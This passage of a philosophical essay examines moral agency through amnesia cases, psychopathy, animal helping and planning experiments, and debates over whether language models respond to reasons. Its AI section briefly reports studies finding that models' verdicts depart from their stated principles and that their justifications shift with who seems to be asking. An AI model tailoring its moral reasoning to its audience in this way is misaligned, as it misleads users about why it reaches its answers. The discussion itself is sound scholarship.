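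McCormick and colleagues think that healthy people first recoil from the killing, then picture the scene and its consequences, and so come to appreciate the lives they would save. The patients seldom pictured the hardest scenarios, and said they had relied on a gut feeling against harming anyone. Their skin responses also showed more arousal than the healthy men's, but this was true in every kind of scenario, including one about how many turnips to harvest, and the gap was not much larger for the killings. The patients may have found the whole task stressful, rather than being overwhelmed by the thought of killing in particular.

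The study also compares these patients with six vmPFC patients from earlier research, who had said yes about 70% of the time. The two patient groups clearly differ. However, the vmPFC patients answered much like the healthy men in the new study, even though they had accepted more killings than the healthy people in the earlier research. Answers to these dilemmas evidently vary a good deal between samples, which is a reason for caution about any result from five people.

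Other studies have had mixed results. Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, found no unusual reluctance to harm in their amnesic patients. McCormick and colleagues suggest that this was because Craver's patients were asked what was morally acceptable, which is a less emotional question than what they themselves would do, or because some of them had damage to the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, tested the first explanation by asking the question in both a personal and an abstract way, and found that the wording made no difference. Their patients were less willing than other people to accept the harm, except for one whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides. That exception fits the second explanation, but it is only one patient.

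Verfaellie and colleagues conclude that people need this kind of mental simulation to weigh an action against its outcome, but the results don't support so strong a conclusion. In the 2016 study, the patients answered normally in less personal scenarios, some of which also involve weighing one life against several. Patients who refused to kill an injured sailor may also have weighed the action against its outcome, since many people think refusing is right.

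The patients' accounts of their method are more revealing. They took each case as it came, whereas the healthy men developed general policies as they worked through the scenarios, such as accepting a killing if the victim was dying anyway or if they themselves were responsible for the whole group. This difference fits Kennett's view of acting on principle. But building up a policy over 50 scenarios requires remembering earlier answers, so a written list of those answers might have helped the patients as much as restoring their episodic memory.

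Keven, Kurczek and colleagues (2018), in *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia*, asked four people with amnesia to tell the story of a boy and a dog looking for a lost frog from a picture book, with all 24 pages in front of them. The four linked each event to earlier ones about as well as 11 people without amnesia, though two of the four mentioned the search less often. If people with amnesia can connect events when somebody else supplies the details, they may also be able to follow an account of what they did last week and see what they did wrong.

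None of these experiments observed how people treat others. The closest evidence is a questionnaire completed by relatives of the five men. The relatives mostly reported that the men had become easily overwhelmed and more dependent on others, but they also noticed some changes in sensitivity and impulsiveness like those after vmPFC damage. So hippocampal damage may affect conduct more than the positive descriptions of H.M. and K.C. suggest. A man who has withdrawn from company because he can't remember anyone's news may simply have fewer chances to be considerate.

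### A past that feels like someone else's

R.B. had the opposite problem from K.C. After a car hit him, his memories didn't feel like his own. The psychologist Stanley Klein and the philosopher Shaun Nichols described his case in 2012. The feeling of ownership later returned, so R.B. could compare remembering with and without it.

For Gerrans and Kennett, R.B. is a clearer example than any amnesic patient, because he lost autonoetic awareness but kept his memories. If full agency depends on that awareness, he should have found it hard to act on old commitments or to feel answerable for what he had done before the accident. But Klein and Nichols were interested in memory and the sense of self, and they wrote little about his moral life. Like the judge who promised to sell her house, he could presumably have worked out that an old debt was still his. It would be useful to know whether he would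 have paid it grudgingly, as if it were someone else's.

### Growing up without episodic memory

H.M. was 27 when he lost the ability to form new memories of his life, and K.C. was about 30. By then, both had learned to keep promises and care about other people. Gerrans and Kennett could therefore say that both men relied on selves they had formed earlier. Cases like theirs suggest that someone can remain a moral agent without mental time travel, but becoming one might still require it.

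People with *developmental amnesia*, whose hippocampi were damaged at birth or in childhood, are a better test. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three of them in 1997. They couldn't reliably remember the day's events, yet they attended ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and acquired a fairly normal stock of facts. H.C., whose results Craver and colleagues mention alongside K.C.'s, also has developmental amnesia. She was no more inclined than other people to live for present pleasure, and she made normal choices between earlier and later rewards. Some concern for the future can apparently develop without normal episodic memory. Researchers have paid much less attention to how such people learn to apologise or keep a secret, which would be more relevant here.

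Early damage to the front of the brain can have far worse effects. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had lied and stolen for years and showed little remorse. Unlike E.V.R., they also did badly on tests of social and moral reasoning, as if they had never learned what he still knew. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, and early injuries may affect development in many ways. But the contrast with developmental amnesia suggests that children depend more on working emotional signals than on mental time travel to learn what counts as a moral reason.

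### Psychopathy and the harm one can intend

Many psychopaths live as though their past and future didn't concern them, even though they don't have amnesia. Psychologists usually assess psychopathy with a checklist by Robert Hare, which includes callousness and lack of remorse as well as impulsiveness and a lack of realistic long-term goals. In 2014, Levy argued that psychopaths' poor mental time travel limits the harm they can intend.

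People can suffer harms that a mouse can't, because they have lives that extend over time, with memories and plans that matter to them. Levy thinks nobody can intend this kind of harm without understanding what a person is and why being one is valuable. He also thinks psychopaths lack this understanding because they are bad at mental time travel. A psychopath who kills may intend to cause pain or to remove an obstacle, but on this view he can't intend to destroy a person's life in the full sense. He would still deserve some blame, but less than an ordinary murderer.

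The evidence for the impairment is mostly indirect. Psychopaths often plan badly, and in some experiments they keep making a response that has begun to cost them money. But the checklist counts impulsiveness and aimlessness towards the diagnosis, so people who score highly on it can be expected to plan badly. They might also imagine the future well but not be moved by it. Arielle Baskin-Sommers and colleagues found in 2016 that people with more psychopathic traits did feel regret when a gamble they had rejected turned out better, but the prospect of regret influenced their choices less. To feel regret, they had to compare what had happened with what might have happened. K.C. showed almost the opposite pattern, in that he couldn't name a regret but chose as though he wanted to avoid one.

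K.C.'s case raises another problem for Levy. If people need mental time travel to understand what a person is, K.C. should have lacked that understanding too, but he seems to have known well what a murderer permanently takes from a victim. Levy could reply that K.C. learned this before his accident, whereas a psychopath never learned it. This reply would be hard to defend if people with developmental amnesia turned out to understand this too.

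Some psychopaths also seem to have a good practical grasp of other people's futures. A psychopathic blackmailer who threatens to end a politician's career knows that she has plans and relies on how much she would hate to lose them. Levy could say that the blackmailer knows this only as facts, without any feeling for what such a loss is like. But if the facts are enough for him to pick the threat that will hurt her most, it is hard to deny that he intends the harm. If psychopaths do deserve less blame, Kennett's explanation, that they don't care about the reasons they find, looks more promising.

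## Animals as trackers of reasons and as planners

A psychopath may recognise a reason to help someone and not care about it. Some animals seem to do the opposite, helping each other although they probably have no concept of a reason. Others store food or keep tools for the next day, which looks like planning. An animal could help without planning or plan without helping, so we need to consider them separately.

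### Rats that free a trapped companion

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) shut a rat in a plastic tube once a day for 12 days while its cagemate roamed outside. The free rat could open the tube by pushing hard enough to tip the door over, but nobody taught it how. Learning this took about a week, and by the end 23 of the 30 free rats were regularly opening the door within minutes. Only 5 of 40 rats did so in the control groups, which had an empty tube, a tube holding a toy rat, or an empty tube with the cagemate loose behind a screen.

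Nine other rats could open two tubes, one holding a cagemate and one holding five chocolate chips. They opened both equally quickly, and their companions got an average of 1.5 chips. Rats with no companion to free ate nearly all five. The researchers concluded that rats open the door to end distress, but allowed that the distress might be the free rat's own.

A simpler explanation is that rats like company. In the original study, nine rats kept opening the door even when it released the companion into a separate arena, but they had first learned to open it when the two could meet afterwards. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) cite two studies in which inexperienced rats didn't keep opening a door that let the companion out further away from them.

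Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*. They put a divider between the rats, so the freed rat always came out on the other side. Five of 8 rats regularly freed a cagemate and 4 of 8 freed a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, while none of 8 learned to open an empty tube. In a second group, 31 of 56 rats became regular openers. The hope of contact is therefore unlikely to fully explain the behavior, though the divider was clear and had holes, so the rats could still see and probably smell each other.

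Earlier, *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) had found that rats didn't free strangers of another strain unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. In that experiment the two rats stayed together after the door opened. Perhaps rats are choosier about whom they spend time with than about whom they let out.

### Whether the rats respond to distress

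Nugroho and colleagues doubt that the trapped rat is distressed at all. Rats live in burrows, and a tube is much like one. They describe an experiment in which rats were locked in the same model of tube for ten minutes and then pressed a lever to get back in. In their own experiment, rats that had been locked in still spent more time in and near the open tube than chance would predict.

This evidence isn't decisive, because being able to leave matters. Someone can enjoy sitting in her car and still hate being locked in it. But Nugroho and colleagues also mention a study that first used a much tighter cylinder, in which the trapped rats struggled and were clearly distressed. The free rats avoided that cylinder and never pressed the lever to open it. A defender of rat empathy could say that too much distress overwhelms a helper, as it sometimes does with people, but the theory becomes hard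 to test if mild distress leads to helping and severe distress prevents it.

Habit probably also plays a part. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) found that after a series of trials with a trapped companion, rats kept opening the box when it was empty. But in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), all the rats had learned the door-opening movement beforehand, and they still opened the door faster and more often for a cagemate than when there was nothing behind it. Habit can't explain that difference. They were even keener to open it for food.

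The hardest possibility to exclude is that the free rat is relieving its own discomfort. According to *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, rats free their companions less often after taking a drug that reduces anxiety. Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues tested this in 2019 by giving free rats a dark compartment to retreat to, which rats prefer to a bright arena. All but one of the rats with this escape route still learned to open the tube, though they took longer. So they weren't only trying to escape an unpleasant scene. But if the trapped rat's distress moved them, we would expect them to open the tube sooner when it struggled more, and they didn't.

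Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Animal empathy reconsidered* that rats have a variant of empathy that falls short of the full human kind. Our claim here is more modest. Many rats open the door partly because a companion is trapped, and being trapped is often bad for a rat, so these rats seem to track a reason to help. They may do so through a proxy that is less reliable in a laboratory tube than in a collapsed burrow.

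### Hurley's islands of practical rationality

The ward's dispenser also tracks a reason to prevent harm, and a sceptic can say that this reason belongs to its engineers. The philosopher Susan Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal's reasons can be its own even if the animal lacks general concepts, meaning abilities that work in any context. For example, someone who understands "more than" can apply it to fruit, rank or rainfall, and draw conclusions about things they have never dealt with.

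Hurley thinks acting for a reason requires much less than this. An agent's actions must depend on how its aims combine with what it perceives, so that it can try different means to the same end. Some behaviour fails this condition, such as when a rat keeps approaching the place where food usually arrives even though approaching makes the experimenter withhold it. But the same rat will press a lever less once pressing stops producing food, so its pressing depends on what it has learned about means and ends.

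The second condition is that the agent can make mistakes. A thermostat adjusts its output to reach a target, but its behaviour alone doesn't determine whether it is pursuing one temperature badly or another well. Hurley thinks an animal's behaviour can count as a mistake because its abilities have an evolved function and it controls what it does in a complex and flexible way. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this, but points out that philosophers also have trouble explaining what makes it true that a person is following one rule badly and not another rule well, so general concepts don't obviously solve the problem.

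An animal that meets both conditions may do so only in certain contexts, which Hurley calls "islands of practical rationality". Her best example is Sheba, a chimpanzee who was offered two dishes of sweets. The dish she pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and she got the one that was left. She kept pointing to the larger amount, so she got the smaller one. Sheba already knew the numerals from 1 to 4, and when the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals, she immediately began choosing the smaller number. When they brought back the sweets, she went back to pointing to the larger amount.

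Hurley thinks a later experiment counts against the explanation that Sheba understood all along but couldn't stop herself from pointing at food. Five chimpanzees chose between a dish of sweets and a dish with a numeral in it. Three of them did as well as they had with two numerals, even though one option was now real food. Hurley grants that the two explanations are hard to separate, but she needs only the possibility that an animal's reasons are available to it in one setting and not in another.

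If Hurley is right, a rat that frees its cagemate could be acting for its own reason, even if it could never recognise a similar reason elsewhere. It would be doing more than the dispenser, which has a function but only one response to each entry. It still wouldn't be a reason responder in Jones's sense, because Hurley's conditions concern how an animal pursues its ends, and an animal can pursue an end flexibly without being able to ask whether the end is worth pursuing.

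### Rowlands's moral subjects

Mark Rowlands's *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) begins with an elephant called Grace, who tried to lift Eleanor, a collapsed old matriarch from another family, back to her feet and stayed with her. Most people who think Grace acted out of compassion would still hesitate to call her a moral agent. Rowlands thinks she could have acted out of compassion without being one, because philosophers have conflated acting from a moral motive with being responsible for what one does. He calls an individual that can act from moral motives a *moral subject*, and reserves "moral agent" for one that is also responsible for its actions.

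According to Rowlands, a moral subject is sensitive to the features that make situations good or bad. We must be able to assess this sensitivity as correct or incorrect, and it must come from a reliable mechanism, so an animal that is kind only by chance doesn't qualify. The sensitivity can take the form of an emotion. If Grace's distress at Eleanor's suffering moves her to help, she is responding to the suffering, which is what makes helping good, and she doesn't have to think that suffering is bad to do so.

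This is close to Arpaly's account of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim for the reasons that in fact make helping right. Grace is a purer case, because she presumably has no moral beliefs. The rats are harder to classify. A rat that frees its companion only to calm itself resembles Kant's shopkeeper, who treats his customers fairly for the sake of his business. The experiment with the dark compartment suggests that the rats aren't acting only to calm themselves, but it doesn't show that they care about their companions.

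The view that moral subjects are not accountable also fits what we know about animals that people scold. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz asked owners to tell their dogs not to eat a treat and then leave the room. Some dogs ate the treat, and others didn't because the experimenter had removed it. The dogs' "guilty look" depended on whether the owner scolded them, not on whether they had disobeyed. A dog can learn from a scolding, but this look is not evidence that it understands why it is being scolded.

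### Korsgaard's reason for denying animals moral agency

Christine Korsgaard argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that people have duties to other animals, so she counts them as moral patients. But she thinks they can't be moral agents, because they lack reflective distance. On her view, an antelope that fears a lion sees the lion as something to run from. It is aware of the lion, but not of its fear as the ground on which it is about to act, so it can't ask whether the fear is a good ground. Intelligence alone doesn't change this, since a cleverer antelope would find a better escape route without considering whether to escape.

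One reply to Korsgaard is that some animals monitor their own minds. Robert Hampton showed in 2001 that rhesus monkeys could decline a memory test in exchange for a smaller reward, and tended to do so when they had forgotten the answer. Korsgaard can accept this, because a monkey that detects a gap in its memory has some access to its own state but hasn't asked whether its wish for the reward is a good reason to take the test.

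Rowlands has a better reply, which is that thinking about a motive doesn't by itself give control over it. Korsgaard's argument suggests that an animal without reflection is at the mercy of its motives, whereas a person can step back and take control. But something also causes the person's judgement of her motive. If the antelope is at the mercy of its fear, it is unclear why the person isn't at the mercy of whatever makes her endorse or reject her own fear.

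This is a strong objection to the idea that only reflection can turn an impulse into a moral motive, but it does much less to show that animals can be accountable. When a colleague tells the nurse that she neglects rude patients, she can consider whether he is right and change how she does her rounds. She may have no ultimate control over what she finds convincing, but she can recognize his complaint as a reason to change, and nobody can complain to an elephant in this way. Rowlands doesn't claim otherwise. He and Korsgaard disagree about whether Grace deserves moral credit for her motive, but they agree that nobody could have blamed her for walking past.

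### Jays that store breakfast

Being accountable over time seems to require some grasp of one's own future. The most famous evidence that animals have such a grasp comes from the western scrub-jay, a bird that hides food. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) kept eight jays in a cage with a compartment at each end. Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007) reports that the birds spent alternate mornings in the two compartments and got breakfast in only one. Then, on a single evening, the researchers gave them whole pine nuts, which they could store. According to Science News' *Bird Plans*, the jays put most of what they stored in the compartment where they had not been given breakfast.

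The jays had only one evening to store food, so they couldn't have learned from earlier trials that food stored there would be useful later. But they might have learned to associate one compartment with hunger, and that association alone might have made them store food there. A second experiment partly rules this out. The jays got peanuts for breakfast at one end and kibble at the other, so neither end was associated with hunger, and in the evening they stored more of each food at the end where they hadn't been given it. Even so, a jay could do this by following a rule such as "store a food where there hasn't been much of it", without thinking about tomorrow.

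In 2021 Piero Amodio and colleagues designed a test to distinguish that rule from foresight, using Eurasian jays. The birds spread their food roughly evenly, which supported neither explanation. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) reports that Canada jays also failed to repeat the scrub-jays' result. However, it still counts as evidence of planning other experiments in which Eurasian jays stored a food that they had eaten their fill of but would want later. These experiments test the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, which holds that only humans can act for a need they don't currently feel. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports that squirrel monkeys succeeded on similar tests, but rats and rhesus macaques apparently failed.

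Scrub-jays at least use detailed information about the past. In an experiment described in *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, jays hid both worms and peanuts. Most of the birds that knew worms go bad looked for worms after a short delay but for peanuts after a long one. Birds whose worms had always been fresh kept looking for worms. The review treats this as part of a graded form of mental time travel, but a jay could also do this by knowing what it stored, where and how long ago, without reliving the event.

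### Apes and ravens that save tools

Tulving, the psychologist who questioned K.C., proposed a test based on an Estonian story about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the pudding because she has no spoon. The next night she goes to bed with a spoon under her pillow. To pass the "spoon test", an animal has to collect a tool in one place because it will need the tool later in another.

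Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave such a test to five bonobos and five orangutans in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). The apes first learned to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. The researchers then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools, and moved the ape to a waiting room for an hour. The ape could get the fruit only if it took a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back. The apes succeeded about 30% of the time, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*. This was more often than in the baseline conditions, even though an ape failed if it forgot the tool on either trip. An orangutan called Dokana later succeeded in 7 of 11 trials with a 14-hour wait.

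Mulcahy and Call tested whether the apes had just come to like the tool because it went with fruit. They removed the apparatus and rewarded four other apes simply for bringing the tool back. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of them never brought it and the other two seldom did, which suggests that the successful apes connected the tool with its use on the apparatus. But the successful apes may still have wanted the fruit when they chose the tool. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* explains that sceptics such as the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf consider this the greatest difficulty in testing foresight, because an animal may prepare to get something it wants now without anticipating any future desire.

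Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) found similar abilities in five ravens. The birds learned to drop a certain stone into a box to release a treat. Later, with the box out of sight, each raven chose one object from a tray that held the stone and several useless things. When the box came back 15 minutes later, the ravens used the stone to get the treat in 86% of trials, and did about as well after 17 hours. In 78% of trials, they chose a bottle cap and later traded it to a person for food. They also usually preferred the stone or the cap to a smaller treat they could eat at once.

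Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf replied that the stone was the only object on the tray that had brought the ravens good food. A bird that had learned to value the stone would choose it every time, even without expecting to see the box again. They wanted a test in which several objects had been useful before and only one would be useful next.

Johan Lind (2018) supported this kind of explanation with computer simulations. His simulated animals had no representation of the future and only learned how valuable each stimulus was. A stimulus that regularly came before food gradually gained value of its own. This learning was enough for the animals to prefer the tool to useless objects and to small immediate rewards, much as the real ravens and apes did. The simulations show only that associative learning could produce these results. Such an explanation must also account for the apes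 that didn't bring a tool when there was no apparatus.

In 2020 Markus Boeckle and colleagues, including Taylor and Suddendorf, ran the kind of test the critics had asked for. New Caledonian crows saw an apparatus with food in it, chose from five objects a few minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Several of the objects had been useful for other apparatuses. The crows chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen and ignored both the other tools and a small piece of food. Past rewards alone can't explain this, since the right choice depended on which apparatus they had seen. But a crow could have learned to value a particular tool after seeing a particular apparatus, so the result is good evidence that the crows prepared for a specific task and weaker evidence that they imagined using the tool. In 2025 *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive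 outcomes?* still treated it as an open question whether animals mentally represent the future and deliberately plan for it.

### Why preparing is different from making a commitment

Even if the crows and apes foresee the task, they need to represent only its future states (the second of the five levels of self-representation) and, at most, themselves as the ones who will carry it out (the third). To see her call as something she owes the family, the nurse also has to know that she promised to make it.

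The experiments also can't show whether an animal holds itself to a decision, because in all of them carrying out the plan is the best way to get food. A raven that passes up a small treat and keeps the stone may only be choosing the larger treat. The nurse calls the family even though she would rather go home and will gain nothing by calling. To show that an animal holds itself to a decision, we would need some sign that it treats giving up the plan as a failure. Sticking to a plan after a better option appears wouldn't be enough, since animals and people often do that out of habit.

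Such signs are most likely to appear when two animals do something together. In 2021 Raphaela Heesen and colleagues reported that chimpanzees and bonobos often looked at and signalled to each other before starting a bout of play or grooming, and again before stopping. Bonobos did so before stopping in 92% of the interactions and chimpanzees in 86%. Bonobos with a close bond spent less time on these exchanges, much as people are less formal with friends. An ape that signals before it leaves may have some sense that its partner expects it to stay, or it may have learned that partners react badly to a sudden exit. In either case, a bout of grooming is much shorter than a night shift.

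### Which animals are trackers, planners or candidates for more

All the animals in these experiments track reasons of some kind. The rats provide the best controlled evidence of tracking moral reasons, but what motivates them remains uncertain. Elephants like Grace look more like Rowlands's moral subjects, though a few striking observations can't rule out other motives the way experiments can.

Great apes and New Caledonian crows are the strongest candidates for planners in a limited sense. Besides saving tools, apes can use one tool to get another in sequences of up to five steps, according to *Why might animals remember?* (2024). Using tools this way resembles the means-end reasoning that Bratman describes. The case for ravens is weaker because they haven't yet passed a test like the crows', and the case for scrub-jays depends on results that haven't been replicated in related species.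 Ferrero conjectures that most, perhaps all, non-human organisms are simple continuous agents, like his pigeon pecking at seeds. He is probably right about most species, but the conjecture is doubtful for these animals.

Great apes are also the best candidates for being more than trackers and planners, because the species that save tools for later use also seem to attend to what a partner expects of them. But they haven't shown that they can question a reason. An ape that stopped helping a companion on discovering that its help did harm would only be tracking reasons better. To count as a reason responder, it would have to be able to doubt whether its urge to help was a good guide, and nobody has yet found a convincing way to test for that without language.

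## Whether AI systems respond to reasons or only track them

Unlike apes, language models can produce pages of argument about whether an urge to help is a good guide. These models are programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to give answers that people find helpful. Philosophers disagreed about artificial moral agents well before such programs were common, partly over whether a moral agent needs a mind.

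### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that a moral agent doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility, so software, animals and organisations can all be moral agents. For them, whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features we use to describe it. At a given level, an agent must be able to change its state in response to a stimulus, change its state without one, and change the rules by which its state changes. They treat morality as a threshold on what we can observe. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

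The ward's original dispenser isn't an agent in this sense because it can't change its own rule. If engineers add the device that adjusts its weights after bad outcomes, a nurse who sees only orders, drawers and outcomes observes a machine that changes its own rules. An engineer who also sees the adjusting program observes one fixed rule for changing the weights, so under her description the machine may not be an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept that agency depends on the description. Their account suits a hospital that wants to monitor software and withdraw it when it does harm, without first settling whether the software has beliefs.

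Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and say that responsibility also requires suitable intentions. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that accountability and responsibility belong together, because identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. The immune system supports her point. It responds to stimuli, changes its own state and adapts. In some people it attacks the joints, and doctors treat it without holding it to account. If moral agents are beings we can hold to account, Floridi and Sanders have described a class of adaptable trackers, and we need some further reason to call any of them moral agents.

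### Whether a moral agent must be able to feel

Véliz argues that AI systems can't respond to moral reasons because they lack *sentience*, the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. She imagines moral zombies, which give to charity and betray their friends just as people do, but feel nothing. Suppose you ask one to stop standing on your foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to your reason, since it has never felt pain. She argues that a moral reason is something that matters to the agent, and that nothing can matter to a being without feelings. In her view, a machine's values could only be items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. If she is right, an agent can't be answerable for its obligations unless things can go well or badly for it.

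Véliz's argument relies on David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. Followers of Kant reject this view, as Kennett does when she bases moral agency on a concern for reasons. Véliz's argument is also more convincing for some moral reasons than for others. Someone who had never felt pain would not fully understand why she shouldn't stand on your foot. It is less clear what she would fail to understand about why she shouldn't give a patient a drug he has refused. Véliz could answer that the refusal wouldn't matter to a being without feelings, however well it understood the rule. The disagreement therefore depends on whether caring about something always involves feeling.

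Véliz considers the objection that a machine would be a moral agent if it responded suitably to moral reasons and to criticism, whatever it felt. She replies that instructions are only proxies for moral reasons. A programmer might instruct a machine not to make people cry, then add an exception for vaccinating children, but the machine will eventually meet a case that the exceptions don't cover. This describes the dispenser better than it describes language models, because nobody writes their responses rule by rule, though training may have given them proxies too. Véliz also replies that blaming machines would let the people who built them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that machines aren't moral agents, since a nurse is a moral agent even when a hospital shares the blame with her.

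She also says that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This was true of the systems she discusses, such as those that target vulnerable people with advertisements for poor-quality colleges. But a language model can now change its advice when told that an allergy test came back negative. Her claim about persuasion therefore needs more defence than it did in 2021, though her argument about feeling doesn't depend on it.

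Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering accountability. He thinks praise and punishment are rational responses only to conscious beings. But holding someone to account also involves asking her to explain herself and do better. This isn't obviously pointless with a being that could do both but felt nothing.

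### Claims that machines respond to reasons

Other philosophers set feelings aside and look for responsiveness to reasons. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) argues that a machine acts when we can reasonably explain its behaviour by the reasons it gives, even if we can also explain it by its program. He imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are beginning to rust. She asks how it knows, and it says that a mechanic found the rust and advised it to avoid water. Hooker thinks that if she can routinely have conversations like this with the robot, she can rationally treat it as an agent.

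A language model can now keep up such a conversation without ever having been near the dishes. Hooker requires the reasons to explain the robot's behaviour, and the owner can't find out whether they do just by asking for more reasons. She would have to get the robot's joints repaired and see whether it then washes the dishes.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, gave language models moral dilemmas and then introduced new considerations, including personal relationships and social pressure. Porter counted changed verdicts as evidence of responsiveness to reasons, and would have counted fixed verdicts as evidence against it. This test gets some cases backwards. If the nurse hands over the penicillin because a consultant shouts at her, she has changed her verdict but become less responsive to reasons, whereas standing firm would show that she can tell a reason from a threat.

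Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, already show weak reasons-responsiveness. She calls these models emergent agents, and reserves genuine agency for future systems that also have continuity over time and a stable personality. Her argument starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in neurons or in silicon. Researchers have found internal states in language models that correspond to concepts such as honesty and risk, and that help produce the models' output. She argues that these states are thoughts if they do what thoughts do in people.

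A functionalist still has to check that a model's internal states play the same role as the states involved in a person's response to reasons. A model tracks risk if it has an internal state that corresponds to risk and affects its output. To take the risk as a reason, it would also need a state that plays a part in doubting whether the risk is real and whether it matters. If "weak" reasons-responsiveness has its usual meaning, it requires only that the system respond to a sufficient reason in at least one possible case, a standard Fischer and Ravizza rejected as too low.

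Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide these models at all. A model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the system usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that this variation isn't choice, and that models don't own their outputs as commitments. He is right about randomness, since a nurse who decided about the penicillin by rolling dice wouldn't be choosing more freely. His point about commitments is harder to answer than his denial that reasons guide models. Describing a model as a calculation of probabilities doesn't rule out that reasons guide it, just as describing the nurse's neurons doesn't rule out that reasons guide her.

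### Commitment to a norm

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, thinks that a machine could have commitments, and that strong enough commitments to the relevant norms would make it accountable. Conforming to a norm isn't sufficient for accountability, as the dispenser illustrates, and it isn't necessary either, because we blame agents who break norms. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein describes committed agents as ready to criticise themselves or accept criticism when they fall short, and to try to do better.

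He doubts that anyone will soon be able to read beliefs from a model's internal states, so he proposes a behavioural test for *meta-reflection*, the capacity to keep doing as well as one's limits allow by changing how one thinks when those limits change. Early in the night, the nurse can trust herself to notice a wrong label, but by five in the morning she can't, so she reads each label aloud and puts off jobs that can wait. Similarly, if engineers halved its computing time for each order, a model committed to patients' safety would keep checking allergies and cut something else.

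But a good chess program also changes how it searches as its clock runs down. Managing its limits well shows that an agent pursues a goal robustly, but it doesn't show that the agent would accept criticism or could ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the chess program is committed only to the norms of chess. That reply would imply that an agent can be committed to a norm and still be only a reason tracker, because a reason responder in Jones's sense can question the norm.

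### Why talk of reasons is weak evidence

The nurse's explanation of why she withheld the dose is fair evidence that she took the allergy to be a reason, since most people learn to talk about reasons while learning to act on them. A language model learns from text in which people give reasons for almost everything, so it could produce a fluent explanation whether or not the reasons it cites influenced its verdict.

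*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral justifications as comparable to or better than those of professional ethicists. It also cites evidence that models' verdicts on particular cases depart from their stated principles, and that their justifications change depending on who seems to be asking. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the term "moral ventriloquism" for moral vocabulary without matching reasoning. Using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, it reports that models may invoke different principles but uniformly write in the style of his most advanced level, at which people reason from general principles.

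Verdicts alone can be just as misleading. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested models from several stages of training on posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could answer only with a label for "at fault" or "not at fault". Before any of the later training, they almost always gave the same label, whatever the post described. If they had been tested only on posts for which that label was correct, they would have appeared to judge the quarrels very well.

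People also make up explanations afterwards, as Haidt's work suggests, so a false explanation doesn't prove that someone isn't a reason responder. Four things would be better evidence than fluent explanations that a model is one:

1. Its verdicts change when the morally relevant facts change, but not when only the wording does.
2. The reasons it gives are the ones that produce its verdicts.
3. When someone shows it that a rule is flawed, it corrects the rule and applies the correction to new kinds of case.
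4. It gives way to good arguments and not to bad ones.

### Changing the facts and changing the words

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and changed their meaning with slight rewording. In one, a man cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, and changing one letter turns "shame" into "shave". In another, someone always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the reworded version, they pay off debts before buying food for their children. People's average rating of the debtor's behaviour fell from 2.56 to −0.32 (higher numbers mean morally better), while the rating from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

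The model seems to have responded to debts being paid on time, which usually goes with being responsible, much as the dispenser responds to an entry in the record. People also disagreed more about the version with the children, while the model's ratings hardly varied. But this is only one of the 30 pairs, and GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model even when OpenAI released it in July 2024. The result illustrates a kind of mistake to look for, but it is poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

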